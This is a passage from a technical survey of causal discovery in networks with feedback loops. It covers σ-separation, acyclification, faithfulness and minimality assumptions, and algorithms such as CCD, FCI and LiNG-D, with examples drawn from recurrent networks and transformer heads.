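These results bear on networks that store activations at low precision, since such activations are technically discrete. However, Neal warns that discretising a continuous system does not make d-separation valid, because the discrete system may have no solution or several. For example, the equations $x_1 = 0.5x_2 + 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.5x_1 + 0.4$ have one solution, with both units at 0.8. If each unit rounds its result to the nearest whole number, there are two solutions, one with both units at 0 and one with both at 1.

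### The definition of σ-separation

A strongly connected component is a maximal set of variables in which each influences all the others, directly or through a chain. The four-unit example has two components, $\{1, 2, 3\}$ and $\{4\}$.

Take two variables outside a conditioning set $S$. A path between them is σ-blocked by $S$ if it contains at least one of the following:

- a collider that is not in $S$ and has no descendant in $S$;
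- a non-collider that is in $S$ and has an arrow along the path to a variable in a different strongly connected component.

The set $S$ σ-separates the two variables if it σ-blocks every path between them. Colliders are treated as in d-separation, but a conditioned non-collider does not block a path if its outgoing arrows along the path all stay inside its own component. In an acyclic graph, each variable is its own component, so the two rules agree. In a graph with loops, every σ-separation is also a d-separation, but the converse can fail.

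In the four-unit graph, conditioning on units 1 and 2 no longer separates 3 from 4. Unit 2 is a non-collider on $4 \to 2 \to 3$, but its arrow leads to unit 3, which is in the same component, so the path stays open. σ-separation implies no independences in this graph.

Solving the loop's equations together shows why. Each of units 1, 2 and 3 becomes a function of $x_4$ and all three noise terms $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. The solved equations contain no loop, but all three units depend directly on unit 4 and have noise in common. Forré and Mooij use this step to prove that σ-separation is valid whenever the variables in each component are functions of the component's outside causes and its noise. Their proof doesn't require linear equations or a density, and it also covers hidden common causes.

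### Acyclification

We can carry out the same step on the graph instead of the equations. The result is an acyclic graph, called an acyclification, whose d-separations are exactly the σ-separations of the original. Spirtes introduced an early version, the collapsed graph:

1. Remove all edges inside each strongly connected component.
2. Number the component's members in any order, and draw an arrow from each member to every member with a higher number.
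3. If an outside variable has an arrow to any member, give it an arrow to all of them.

In the four-unit graph, this produces $1 \to 2$, $1 \to 3$ and $2 \to 3$, plus arrows from 4 to all three. Forré and Mooij replace the arbitrary order with shared hidden causes among the members, which gives the same separations. Mooij and Claassen stress that the added edges between components have no causal meaning, so the new arrow $4 \to 3$ does not mean that the input acts directly on unit 3.

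Acyclification loses much information. There are 18 ways to wire three units so that each influences the others, and seven ways for an input to feed at least one of them. All 126 combinations have the same acyclification, so σ-separation cannot distinguish them. If d-separation were valid, the independence of 3 and 4 given 1 and 2 would leave only ten combinations. In all ten, the input feeds exactly one unit, either 1 or 2. If we also knew that the loop ran $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 1$, we could conclude that the input feeds unit 2.

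The points where a loop feeds other parts of the network are easier to find. Suppose that unit 3 also feeds an output, unit 5. The arrow $3 \to 5$ leaves the component, so conditioning on unit 3 blocks every path from the loop or the input to unit 5. Independence tests could therefore reveal which components of a looped network drive the output, even if they cannot show which ones receive the input. They also cannot show how the loop is wired, because two members of the same component are never σ-separated, whatever the conditioning set.

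Bongers and colleagues note that an intervention can change the components. Holding unit 1 constant removes the edge $3 \to 1$ and breaks the loop. Units 3 and 4 are then independent given unit 2, under either rule. If the input, unit 4, fed unit 3 instead, it would be independent of unit 2, and if it fed only unit 1, it would have no effect on units 2 or 3.

### Independences that σ-separation does not predict

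σ-separation is a guarantee about which independences must hold, and a particular network may have others. In the four-unit loop, let unit 2 apply tanh to its incoming signals. Whether units 3 and 4 remain independent given 1 and 2 depends on where the noise enters.

If unit 2 computes $\tanh(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_4) + e_2$, and units 1 and 3 also add their noise after applying tanh, the determinant contains a product of a slope that depends on $x_3$ and one that depends on $x_4$, which makes units 3 and 4 dependent. If the noise enters before the nonlinearity, as in $\tanh(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_4 + e_2)$, the determinant does not contain $x_4$, and the independence holds exactly.

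An analyst who relies on σ-separation can therefore learn from a surviving independence only after making a further assumption about the equations. If units 3 and 4 are dependent given every conditioning set, an algorithm that wrongly assumes d-separation will conclude that they are adjacent, which suggests an influence that may not exist.

### Which rule applies to which network

Bongers and colleagues summarise when each rule holds for equations with independent noise. Applied to the recordings described above, their conditions lead to the following:

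| Network and recording | Condition | Valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass, or every step of a loop in separate columns | Acyclic graph | d-separation |
| Settled loop with linear units | Unique solution; noise has a density | d-separation |
| Settled loop with discrete values | Unique solution for each component | d-separation |
| Settled loop with nonlinear units and continuous values | Unique solution for each component | σ-separation |

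Tanh, the sigmoid and GELU (a smooth activation function common in transformers) belong in the bottom row because their slopes change with their inputs. Attention and gating also belong there because they multiply signals. Deep equilibrium models built as contractions meet that row's condition, so σ-separation applies to them if their noise terms are independent.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero, is an intermediate case. Its slope is always 0 or 1, so the determinant changes only when a unit switches on or off. The ring of four can also be built with ReLUs in place of tanh and noise that enters before the nonlinearity. On inputs that activate all four units, the determinant is then constant at $1 - w^4$, and units 1 and 3 are independent given 2 and 4. Across all inputs, the determinant takes this value only when every unit is on, so d-separation fails.

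Restricting the analysis to inputs with every unit active does not work in general. If two independent inputs feed the ring, selecting cases where its units are active can make the inputs dependent, for the same reason that conditioning on a collider does.

The choice of rule also affects which algorithm to use. Some methods for graphs with loops assume d-separation. FCI was designed for acyclic graphs, but with suitable assumptions it remains correct for graphs with loops under σ-separation.

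### When neither rule holds

Some recordings satisfy neither rule. One case is a recurrent network with fresh noise at every step, if the analyst treats the steps as rows of data. Suppose that $A$ keeps half of its previous value, $B$ copies the previous value of $A$, and $C$ copies the previous value of $B$. Each also adds new noise with variance 1:

$$A_t = 0.5A_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad B_t = A_{t-1} + v_t, \qquad C_t = B_{t-1} + w_t.$$

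The collapsed graph is $A \to B \to C$, plus an arrow from $A$ to itself. Both rules predict that $A$ and $C$ are independent given $B$, but within a single step their partial correlation is 0.08. $C$ was influenced by the value of $B$ at an earlier step, so conditioning on the value of $B$ at the same step does not remove the association.

Networks with several equilibria can also violate both rules. Forré and Mooij's result allows more than one solution, as long as each component's state is a function of its outside causes and its noise. This condition can fail if the equilibrium depends on what happened before the network settled. For example, two separate loops may receive input from the same upstream unit and each settle in a high or a low state. A brief spike in that unit may push both loops into the high state. The unit's final value is the same with or without the spike, so the loops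 remain dependent given that value, although both rules imply that they are independent.

If a network never settles, it has no equilibrium distribution for either rule to describe. A recording taken after a fixed number of loops captures an unfinished computation, but the researcher can still apply d-separation to the unrolled graph.

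## Faithfulness and minimality as rules for choosing a graph

A fully connected graph always satisfies the Markov condition, so an analyst needs a further assumption about the true graph to choose among the graphs that satisfy the condition. Causal faithfulness is the strictest such assumption in common use, and feedback loops change how the weaker assumptions relate to it and to one another.

### Five alternatives to faithfulness

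The main alternatives make the following assumptions. ("SGS" stands for Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, and "P" for Pearl.)

- **SGS-minimality:** no proper subgraph of the true graph fits.
- **P-minimality:** no fitting graph entails all the separations of the true graph and at least one more.
- **Frugality:** no fitting graph has fewer edges than the true graph.
- **Sparsest Markov representation (SMR):** every fitting graph outside the true graph's equivalence class has more edges. Frugality is the weak form of this rule, because it allows ties.
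- **Maximum d-separation:** every fitting graph outside the true graph's equivalence class entails fewer separations. Park and Raskutti introduced this rule for graphs with loops.

Suppose that tests on three components, $A$, $B$ and $C$, find that $A$ and $C are independent, and find no other independence. Of the 25 directed acyclic graphs on three variables, seven fit these results. One is the collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$, which entails exactly this independence. The other six have an edge between every pair of variables and entail no independence.

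SGS-minimality removes only two of the seven graphs, the full graphs that contain the collider. The other four full graphs survive because deleting any of their edges creates a separation that the data contradict. Every other rule, including faithfulness, selects the collider alone. *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019) reports more generally that, for acyclic graphs, several weaker rules, including frugality, exclude exactly the same graphs as faithfulness does when the data satisfy faithfulness.

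Despite this agreement, the collider can be wrong. In the earlier example of cancelling paths, $A$ acts on $C$ both directly and through $B$, and the data contain the same single independence. The true graph has three edges, so only SGS-minimality allows it. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) explains that such a failure cannot be detected, because the collider accounts for the independences equally well.

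### Cancelling paths in a diamond

The weaker rules do help with some other cancellations. The following system has the structure of an example from Lam (2023), in *Causal Razors*:

$$x_1 = e_1, \quad x_2 = x_1 + e_2, \quad x_3 = x_1 + e_3, \quad x_4 = x_2 - x_3 + e_4,$$

where the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Unit 1 acts on unit 4 through units 2 and 3, and the two paths cancel. The data contain three independences. The graph entails two of them, between 2 and 3 given 1, and between 1 and 4 given both 2 and 3. The third, between 1 and 4 without conditioning, is a result of the cancellation.

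No acyclic graph entails exactly these three independences, so faithfulness rules out every acyclic graph. The PC algorithm correctly deletes the edges 1–4 and 2–3, but then its rules require opposite directions for the edge between 2 and 4. It records the empty set as the separator of 1 and 4, which requires an arrow from 4 to 2, while the separator of 2 and 3 requires an arrow from 2 to 4.

SMR finds the right equivalence class. Only two pairs of variables are ever independent, so any graph that fits needs at least four edges, and every four-edge graph that fits is equivalent to the true one. P-minimality does not single out this class, because it also accepts a five-edge graph whose only separation is between 1 and 4.

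### The order of strength in acyclic graphs

Lam compares eleven such assumptions. For the ones defined above, the order is

$$\text{faithfulness} \Rightarrow \text{SMR} \Rightarrow \text{frugality} \Rightarrow \text{P-minimality} \Rightarrow \text{SGS-minimality} \Rightarrow \text{Markov},$$

and none of the arrows can be reversed. Between faithfulness and SMR lies restricted faithfulness, which rules out misleading independences only between adjacent variables and at trios whose outer variables have no edge between them. This is enough for the PC algorithm to work.

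The maximum d-separation rule also lies between faithfulness and P-minimality, but it is neither stronger nor weaker than SMR. Park and Raskutti construct a distribution over five variables for which SMR chooses an acyclic graph with six edges and six d-separations, while the maximum d-separation rule chooses one with seven of each.

The strong rules, faithfulness and SMR, sometimes accept no graph at all, while frugality, P-minimality and SGS-minimality always accept at least one. Lam also describes a proof that P-minimality becomes the same assumption as faithfulness if all the graphs it accepts must be equivalent, so with that requirement it is no longer guaranteed to accept a graph.

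Marx and colleagues give an example in which even SMR fails. Let $X$ and $Z$ be fair coins, and let $Y$ indicate, with occasional errors, whether they differ. Every pair is independent, although $X$ and $Z$ both cause $Y$, so no graph satisfies faithfulness. Frugality leaves three possible colliders, one with each variable in the middle. If the analyst knows that $Y$ comes last, only the correct one remains.

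### When the order of the layers is known

In a single forward pass, the analyst knows the order of the components, so SGS-minimality is enough. The analyst draws an arrow from an earlier component to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other components that precede the later one. Lam cites a proof that a graph built this way is SGS-minimal. If the joint density is positive everywhere, this graph is also the only SGS-minimal graph with that order. The procedure therefore recovers the true graph, even when paths cancel, if the true graph is itself SGS-minimal.

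SGS-minimality is a much safer assumption than faithfulness. Lam reports an argument by Zhang and Spirtes that it is fairly safe if an arrow means that intervening on the cause can change the effect. In a transformer with twelve layers of twelve heads, the procedure needs 9,504 tests, one for each possible connection between heads. The tests for the last layer condition on 131 other heads, which takes a lot of data. Activations computed without noise can also violate the requirement of a positive density.

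A settled network with loops has no such order, so the analyst has to rely on the stronger rules.

### Real and virtual edges

Applying a sparsity rule to a graph with loops requires deciding what counts as an edge. Park and Raskutti count each pair of units that is adjacent or virtually adjacent once, even if arrows run in both directions. The earlier three-unit loop with one input has four real edges and one virtual edge, so its total is five. Park and Raskutti chose this count because it is the same for all graphs in an equivalence class, whereas the number of real edges can differ. In one of their examples, two equivalent graphs have six and nine real edges, but both have nine in total.

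Counting individual arrows would create a bias against feedback. If two units influence each other and have no other causes, deleting either arrow leaves a one-way graph, which fits any data on two variables. SGS-minimality would therefore always reject the loop if it counted arrows. Counting connected pairs avoids this bias because both graphs have one pair.

Park and Raskutti say that P-minimality implies SGS-minimality in graphs with loops, as it does in acyclic graphs. A loop between two dependent units satisfies P-minimality, because no fitting graph entails more separations. But it violates SGS-minimality under their definition of a subgraph, which compares sets of arrows. The implication holds if SGS-minimality compares total numbers of edges instead.

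### A loop and an acyclic graph with the same skeleton

In acyclic graphs, SMR is weaker than faithfulness. A loop between two linear units, $C$ and $D$, shows why this fails in general. Each has its own input, $A$ or $B$:

$$C = A + 0.5D + e_C, \qquad D = B + 0.5C + e_D.$$

The inputs and noise terms are all independent, with variance 1. The correlation between $A$ and $B$ depends on the conditioning set:

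| Conditioning on | Correlation of $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| $C$ only | −0.27 |
| $D$ only | −0.27 |
| $C$ and $D$ | 0 |

The graph entails both zeros. It also has virtual edges between $A$ and $D$ and between $B$ and $C$, so every pair except $A$ and $B$ counts as adjacent, for a total of five edges.

In one acyclic graph, $A$ and $B$ each cause both $C$ and $D$, and $C$ causes $D$. This graph has the same skeleton as the loop, but the only independence it entails is between $A$ and $B$ without conditioning. It still fits the data, because the Markov condition permits independences that the graph doesn't entail, and it ties with the loop for the fewest edges. The true graph is faithful but violates SMR, because SMR requires it to be strictly sparser than every graph outside its class.

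Park and Raskutti prove the same point with a pair of five-node graphs that differ in the direction of one edge. They also show that if two acyclic graphs have the same skeleton, neither can entail all the separations of the other and more. Frugality remains weaker than faithfulness because it allows the tie, but it no longer implies P-minimality. If the acyclic graph had generated the data and a coincidence had made $A$ and $B$ independent given $C$ and $D$, that graph would still satisfy frugality but would violate P-minimality, because the graph with the loop entails more separations.

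The maximum d-separation rule selects the graph with the loop because it entails two separations, while the acyclic graph entails only one. This rule is weaker than faithfulness. If the true graph is faithful, its separations match all the independences in the data. Any other graph that fits the data can entail no independences beyond these, so a graph outside the true graph's equivalence class must entail fewer.

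| Rule | Follows from faithfulness in acyclic graphs | Follows from faithfulness with loops | Determines the equivalence class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum d-separation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SMR | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frugality | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| P-minimality | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| SGS-minimality (total edges) | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Even the right equivalence class leaves some of the wiring undetermined. Claassen and Mooij (2023), in *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs*, describe the pattern in the table of correlations as a hallmark of cycles, because no acyclic graph can entail it. In this example, we can infer from the pattern that $C$ and $D$ form a loop, but not which input feeds which unit. Swapping the inputs, so that $A$ feeds $D$ and $B$ feeds $C$, gives an equivalent graph.

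These results also depend on d-separation. If $C$ and $D$ are nonlinear, only σ-separation is guaranteed to hold, and $A$ and $B$ are not σ-separated given $C$ and $D$. The loop and the acyclic graph then entail the same independences, so no rule of this kind can distinguish them.

### Four variables with no faithful graph

Park and Raskutti use a distribution with exactly three independences to show that the maximum d-separation rule can succeed where faithfulness fails:

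- 1 and 3 are independent given 2;
- 2 and 4 are independent given 1 and 3;
- 1 and 2 are independent given 4.

The following equations, with independent normal noise of variance 1, produce such a distribution:

$$x_1 = e_1, \quad x_2 = 0.5x_1 + e_2, \quad x_3 = x_2 + e_3, \quad x_4 = x_1 + x_3 + e_4.$$

The graph, $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4$ plus $1 \to 4$, entails the first two independences, but the last one is a coincidence. Units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.45, but both tend to raise unit 4, so conditioning on unit 4 adds a negative association between them. With these weights, the negative association exactly cancels the positive correlation.

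No graph, with or without loops, entails all three independences, so no graph is faithful. The true graph and its equivalents entail two, and every other graph that fits entails at most one, so the maximum d-separation rule identifies the right class. SMR does too, because any graph missing as many edges as the true one would have to entail at least two separations. P-minimality does not, because it also accepts a graph whose only separation is between 1 and 2 given 4.

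The PC algorithm deletes the real edge between units 1 and 2 and returns $1 \to 4 \leftarrow 3 - 2$. This graph violates the Markov condition because it implies that units 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, when they are correlated.

If the analyst allows loops, the maximum d-separation rule does worse than SMR on the diamond. The graph $1 \to 2 \rightleftarrows 3 \leftarrow 4$ also fits the diamond's data and entails two separations, the same number as the true graph, so the rule cannot choose between them. SMR chooses the diamond because it has four edges, while the graph with the loop has five in total.

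Park and Raskutti also build a 12-variable example with loops in which each rule selects a different graph. One graph leaves out an edge and gains 64 separations. The other leaves out three other edges and gains only two separations for each. The rules disagree because one of them counts every conditioning set that separates a pair of variables, and each pair among twelve has 1,024 possible sets. It is hard to see why a network's wiring should favour a higher total.

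### Simulations with five variables

Park and Raskutti tested how often the rules hold on 100 random linear Gaussian models with five variables. They varied the average number of neighbours per variable from one to four, where four means a fully connected graph. They drew nonzero weights with absolute values between 0.25 and 1, and used sample sizes of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. They also tested 100 models each with tree, bipartite and cycle structures.

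On average, SMR held more often than faithfulness, and the maximum d-separation rule held more often than SMR. P-minimality held even more often, but it does not determine a class. Cases in which a faithful graph violates SMR therefore seem uncommon in small random graphs. All the rules held more often with larger samples.

They judged each rule against the results of independence tests at a significance level of 0.001, not against the true independences. At this level, a plain correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to count as a dependence with 100 samples, and about 0.10 with 1,000 samples. Part of the improvement with sample size therefore comes from missing fewer dependences.

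Park and Raskutti then compared how often algorithms based on SMR and maximum d-separation recovered the true skeleton, including virtual edges. On average, both outperformed FCI+, which relies on faithfulness. On dense graphs, however, greedy equivalence search (GES) did best, even though it is a score-based method that cannot represent loops. They attribute this to GES tending to favor dense graphs.

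Their algorithm tests every pair of variables given every possible conditioning set, then checks every directed graph against the results. Five variables require 80 tests and have about a million possible graphs. Six variables have about a billion graphs, and ten have about $10^{27}$. The check must also include separations between distant variables because, as Claassen and Mooij note, two graphs with loops can have the same local separations everywhere and still differ in a distant one.

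The search is easier for acyclic graphs but still slow. The sparsest permutation algorithm builds one graph for each ordering of the variables and keeps the sparsest. Twenty variables have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings. *Localised Natural Causal Learning Algorithms for Weak Consistency Conditions* (Teh, 2024) offers an alternative that takes exponential instead of factorial time, which is still too slow for hundreds of attention heads. Algorithms that assume faithfulness, by contrast, can run in polynomial time on sparse graphs.

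### Later work on graphs with loops

Later research has mostly replaced independences with other properties of the data. *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2019) treats two linear Gaussian graphs as equivalent if they can generate the same set of distributions. This criterion can distinguish some graphs with loops that independence tests cannot, because the graphs have the same separations.

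They generalise faithfulness to cover other exact constraints on the covariances. They also assume that a graph which satisfies only some of the true graph's constraints must have more edges. Their method searches for the graph with the best fit after subtracting a penalty for each arrow. It therefore leaves out any arrow that doesn't expand the set of distributions the graph can produce. For example, it replaces an isolated two-unit loop with a single arrow.

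The method can handle larger graphs because it searches step by step instead of exhaustively. Ghassami and colleagues tested it on 100 random graphs at each of three sizes (5, 20 and 50 variables), using 10,000 samples. The graphs had at most four neighbours per variable and only loops that settle. They checked whether each recovered graph could reproduce distributions that the true graph generates with other weights. The method was partly successful, since with 20 variables, 80% of the recovered graphs could reproduce more than a quarter of these distributions.

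*Differentiable Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Gaussian Models with Latent Confounders* (2026) extends this approach to hidden common causes. It proves, without assuming that the true graph is identifiable, that the best-scoring graph can match the true covariances exactly or arbitrarily closely. Recovering the wiring up to a form of equivalence requires further assumptions, including structural minimality and an algebraic version of faithfulness, which holds for almost every choice of weights.

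For linear models with non-Gaussian noise, *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (2026) shows that equivalent graphs can differ by added or deleted edges as well as by reversed cycles. Graphs in the same equivalence class can therefore have different numbers of edges, and choosing the sparsest is a convention. The paper instead shows how to construct the largest graph in the class, and how to find the edges that all the graphs share.

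According to the review in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, methods that use only independences in graphs with loops still tend to assume faithfulness, in its d-separation or σ-separation form. None of the methods it covers is an efficient search based on the maximum d-separation rule.

### Few edges in a densely connected network

Sparsity rules are hard to justify for the neurons of a trained network because the true graph is dense. Choosing a graph with fewer edges can then cause errors only by leaving out real edges. This is consistent with GES doing better on Park and Raskutti's dense graphs.

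Dense graphs also contain many triangles, where cancellations can be undetectable. Lam reports an argument that P-minimality is relatively safe when the true graph is sparse and has few triangles. The heads of a transformer with twelve layers of twelve heads can form 380,160 triangles. Exact cancellation in any of them would lead to the wrong graph under every rule that implies P-minimality. This count does not measure how often trained networks come close to exact cancellation.

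With real data, the number of edges also depends on how many inputs the analyst records. A test at the 5% level will miss a partial correlation of 0.02 about nine times in ten with 1,000 inputs, but almost never with 100,000. As the analyst records more inputs, the sparsest graph that fits will gain edges until it is as dense as the network. A sparse result may therefore only mean that the sample was small.

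Fewer edges do not always make a simpler model either. In linear Gaussian models, each edge has one coefficient, but Lam shows that with discrete variables a sparser graph can need more parameters than a denser one. For example, if five of six binary components cause the sixth, the graph has five edges and 37 parameters, because the sixth component needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations of its causes. A graph of the same six components in which none has more than two causes can have nine edges and only 19 parameters.

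SGS-minimality avoids these objections because it rules out only edges that the data never require, rather than favoring sparse graphs in general. But dense interactions can make it hard to apply. Martinelli, Soares-Pinto and Rodrigues (2022), in *Shaking the causal tree*, simulated systems of eleven binary variables that interact in groups. When each variable belonged to only one kind of group, conditioning on more of the others made its influence on a target clearer. When they allowed all groups of three to ten variables at once, the variables carried overlapping information, and conditioning on more of them made each one's influence harder to see. The test that recovers a forward pass from its layer order could lose power in the same way, because it conditions on all the other earlier components.

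The case for sparsity is stronger for features, if only a few of them influence any given one. Even then, the rest may have weak influences on it. A sparse map would then be an approximation, and the analyst would have to decide how weak an influence must be to leave it out. None of these rules sets that threshold, because each treats an edge as either present or absent.

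## Algorithms for cyclic graphs and what they return

Algorithms that look for loops in purely observational data fall into two families. The first relies only on independence tests, which can place a loop within a larger graph but usually reveal little about the connections inside it. The second also assumes linear equations and non-Gaussian noise, which can narrow the connections inside a loop to a list of candidates.

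### Partial ancestral graphs

The main independence-based algorithms return a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which records what all the graphs in an equivalence class have in common. A PAG joins two variables if no conditioning set makes them independent, so some of its edges may be virtual. The marks at the ends of an edge describe influence, whether direct or through a chain of other variables:

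- A tail at $A$ on the edge between $A$ and $B$ means that $A$ influences $B$ in every graph in the class.
- An arrowhead at $A$ means that $A$ does not influence $B$ in any of them.
- A circle at $A$ leaves the question open.

The edge $A \to B$ in a PAG means that $A$ influences $B$, possibly through other variables, and that $B$ does not influence $A$. An edge with a tail at both ends indicates a loop. Claassen and Mooij point out that a circle can mean either that the graphs in the class differ at that end of the edge, or that they all match there but the algorithm has not determined this.

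### Richardson's CCD algorithm

The first algorithm of this kind for graphs with loops was Cyclic Causal Discovery (CCD), which Richardson (2013) describes in *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs*, a 1996 paper that went online in 2013. CCD assumes that d-separation is valid, causal faithfulness holds, and there are no hidden common causes.

CCD begins like the PC algorithm, but after finding a collider it also searches for a conditioning set that contains the collider and still separates the two outer variables. No such set exists in an acyclic graph.

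The earlier loop between $C$ and $D$, in which input $A$ feeds $C$ and input $B$ feeds $D$, shows how this works:

1. $A$ and $B$ are independent, so CCD deletes the edge between them. It keeps the other five edges.
2. The empty set separated $A$ from $B$, so $C$ and $D$ must both be colliders. CCD draws arrows from each input to each of them.
3. CCD tests $A$ and $B$ again, with $C$ in the conditioning set. They are dependent given $C$ alone but independent given $C$ and $D$. It records the set $\{C, D\}$, and does the same for the collider at $D$.
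4. Because $D$ belongs to the set recorded for $C$, CCD's rules imply that $D$ influences $C$. By the same reasoning, $C$ influences $D$, so their edge gets a tail at both ends.

The output correctly shows a loop that both inputs influence. However, it has four arrows from the inputs, and each of the two graphs in the class contains only two of them as edges.

Richardson proved that CCD gives different outputs for graphs that are not equivalent, but it can leave a circle, which marks an undetermined endpoint, even where every graph in the equivalence class agrees. The class may also be too large, because some graphs in a PAG may imply the right independences but be unable to reproduce the covariances in the data, as Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues (2012) note in *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis*.

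If each of $p$ variables has at most $r$ neighbours, CCD needs at most on the order of $p^{r^2+4}$ tests. This is polynomial for a fixed $r$, but the exponent is already 13 when $r = 3$. Richardson considers bounds of this kind loose. A later method, CCI, from *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018), also handles hidden common causes. According to Claassen and Mooij, CCI's conclusions are correct, but it misses some conclusions that the data would support.

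If the loop is nonlinear, $A$ and $B$ will generally be dependent given $C$ and $D$. Step 3 then finds no separating set, so CCD can no longer detect the loop. Mooij and Claassen report that CCD's output is still correct under σ-separation if the data satisfy σ-faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from a σ-separation.

### An exact search for small nonlinear systems

In *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, Forré and Mooij (2018) present what they believe is the first algorithm to allow loops, nonlinear equations and hidden common causes together. It can also combine observational data with data from interventions.

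The algorithm treats discovery as an optimisation problem. It weights each independence test by $\log p_j - \log \alpha$, where $p_j$ is the test's p-value and $\alpha$ is the significance level. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a p-value of 0.5 gives a weight of 3.9 in favour of independence, while a p-value of $10^{-10}$ gives a weight of 18.4 against it. A general-purpose solver finds the graph that minimises the total weight of the test results it contradicts. Strong dependences therefore usually count for more than apparent independences, and one wrong test does not necessarily determine the result, as it can in PC.

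The algorithm judges whether an edge exists by solving the problem twice, once with the edge required and once with it forbidden. The difference between the two best scores measures how strongly the data support the edge.

According to Mooij and Claassen, the method can handle only about five to seven variables in practice. Each pair of variables can have an arrow in one direction, the other, both or neither, with or without a hidden common cause, which makes eight possibilities per pair. This gives about a billion possible graphs on five variables and about $9 \times 10^{18}$ on seven.

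Forré and Mooij expected σ-faithfulness to hold for typical nonlinear systems. It held in all their sufficiently nonlinear simulations, but they had not proved it. Linear loops generally violate it because they have extra independences that d-separation predicts and σ-separation does not. Weakly nonlinear loops come close to violating it. In the earlier ring of four tanh units with weights of 0.5, units 1 and 3 are so weakly dependent given units 2 and 4 that a test would usually find them independent. An algorithm that assumes σ-faithfulness would then wrongly rule out a loop containing both units 1 and 3.

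### FCI on data from loops

Mooij and Claassen proved that the FCI algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and colleagues designed for acyclic graphs with hidden common causes, also works unchanged on data from systems with feedback loops. If the model is simple, σ-faithfulness holds, and there is no selection bias, FCI is sound, meaning that every mark in its output is correct, and complete, meaning that it finds every arrowhead and tail shared by all the equivalent graphs.

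The proof uses acyclification. A graph with loops gives FCI the same independences as any of its acyclifications. If one variable influences another in all of these acyclic graphs, or in none of them, the same holds in the original graph.

Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 form a loop, $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 1$. Input $A$ feeds unit 1, input $B$ feeds unit 2, and unit 3 feeds an output, $O$. With perfect tests, FCI draws an edge from each input to each unit, with a circle at the input and an arrowhead at the unit. It joins each pair of units by an edge with circles at both ends, and it draws $3 \to O$.

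| Question | Answer from the PAG |
|---|---|
| Does unit 3 feed the output directly? | Yes |
| Do unit 3 and the output have a hidden common cause? | No |
| Do the units influence the inputs? | No |
| Do the inputs influence the units? | Possibly, but hidden common causes could also explain the dependence |
| Do units 1 and 2 influence the output? | Undetermined |
| Do units 1, 2 and 3 form a loop? | Possibly |
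| Which unit does each input feed? | Undetermined |
| How are the three units connected? | Undetermined |

If the analyst can rule out hidden common causes, they can conclude that both inputs influence all three units, but at least 888 graphs still fit. In 882 of them, the three units form a single component, and the other six have no loops.

Mooij and Claassen prove in general that FCI's output can rule out a loop between two variables but never confirm one. A loop always appears as a block of variables in which every pair is joined by an edge with a circle at each end, and an acyclic graph could have produced the same block. Someone studying a recurrent network already knows from the architecture that loops exist, so the greater loss is that the output doesn't show which connections inside the block are absent.

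The result also assumes there is no selection bias. An analyst who kept only the inputs that a model answers correctly would introduce this bias, because the answer is a common effect of many components. *σ-Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (2025) introduces a type of graph that represents loops along with hidden common causes and selection.

### When FCI's search becomes too slow

According to Mooij and Claassen, FCI can handle hundreds or thousands of variables if the causal model is sparse enough. Sparse wiring is not enough if the network has loops. No conditioning set σ-separates two members of the same loop, so FCI tests every set of neighbours for each such pair.

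A ring of 20 units has only 20 connections, but its 190 pairs of units need about 50 million tests. A ring of 50 units would need about $3 \times 10^{17}$ tests. FCI is therefore practical for large networks only if their loops are small.

CCD can do better if the units are linear. A linear ring of 50 units has no virtual edges, so CCD can separate every unconnected pair and return the 50 connections. It cannot determine the ring's direction, because reversing a cycle leaves the independences unchanged.

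### What non-Gaussian noise adds

Linear models with non-Gaussian noise allow more precise conclusions, because the data contain information beyond correlations. Take the earlier loop of two units:

$$x_1 = 0.5x_2 + e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.5x_1 + e_2.$$

When the noise is normal, a one-way model, $x_2 = 0.8x_1 + u$ with $u$ independent of $x_1$, fits equally well. Now let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be independent coin flips, each equal to 1 or −1. The correlations stay the same, but the values of $x_1$ and $u = x_2 - 0.8x_1$ are as follows:

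| $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $x_1$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.67 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.67 | 1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.4 |

$x_1$ and $u$ are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because each value of $x_1$ occurs with only one value of $u$. The one-way model is therefore wrong. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains the general principle, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent noise terms are independent of each other, then any term that appears in both must be normally distributed. Both $x_1$ and $u$ contain $e_1$ and $e_2$.

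Lacerda and colleagues use this principle to find all the linear models that fit. Their method, LiNG-D, runs independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for independent noise terms that could have produced the data. At most one of these terms may be normal. ICA recovers the equations but not which unit each equation belongs to. For the two-unit loop, it finds

$$x_1 - 0.5x_2 = e_1, \qquad x_2 - 0.5x_1 = e_2.$$

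Assigning the first equation to unit 1 and the second to unit 2 gives the true loop. The opposite assignment gives $x_2 = 2x_1 - 2e_1$ and $x_1 = 2x_2 - 2e_2$, a loop with both weights equal to 2. Only these two models fit, and only the true loop settles to an equilibrium. The method doesn't need causal faithfulness, because it infers the connections from the equations instead of from independences.

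### Reversed cycles

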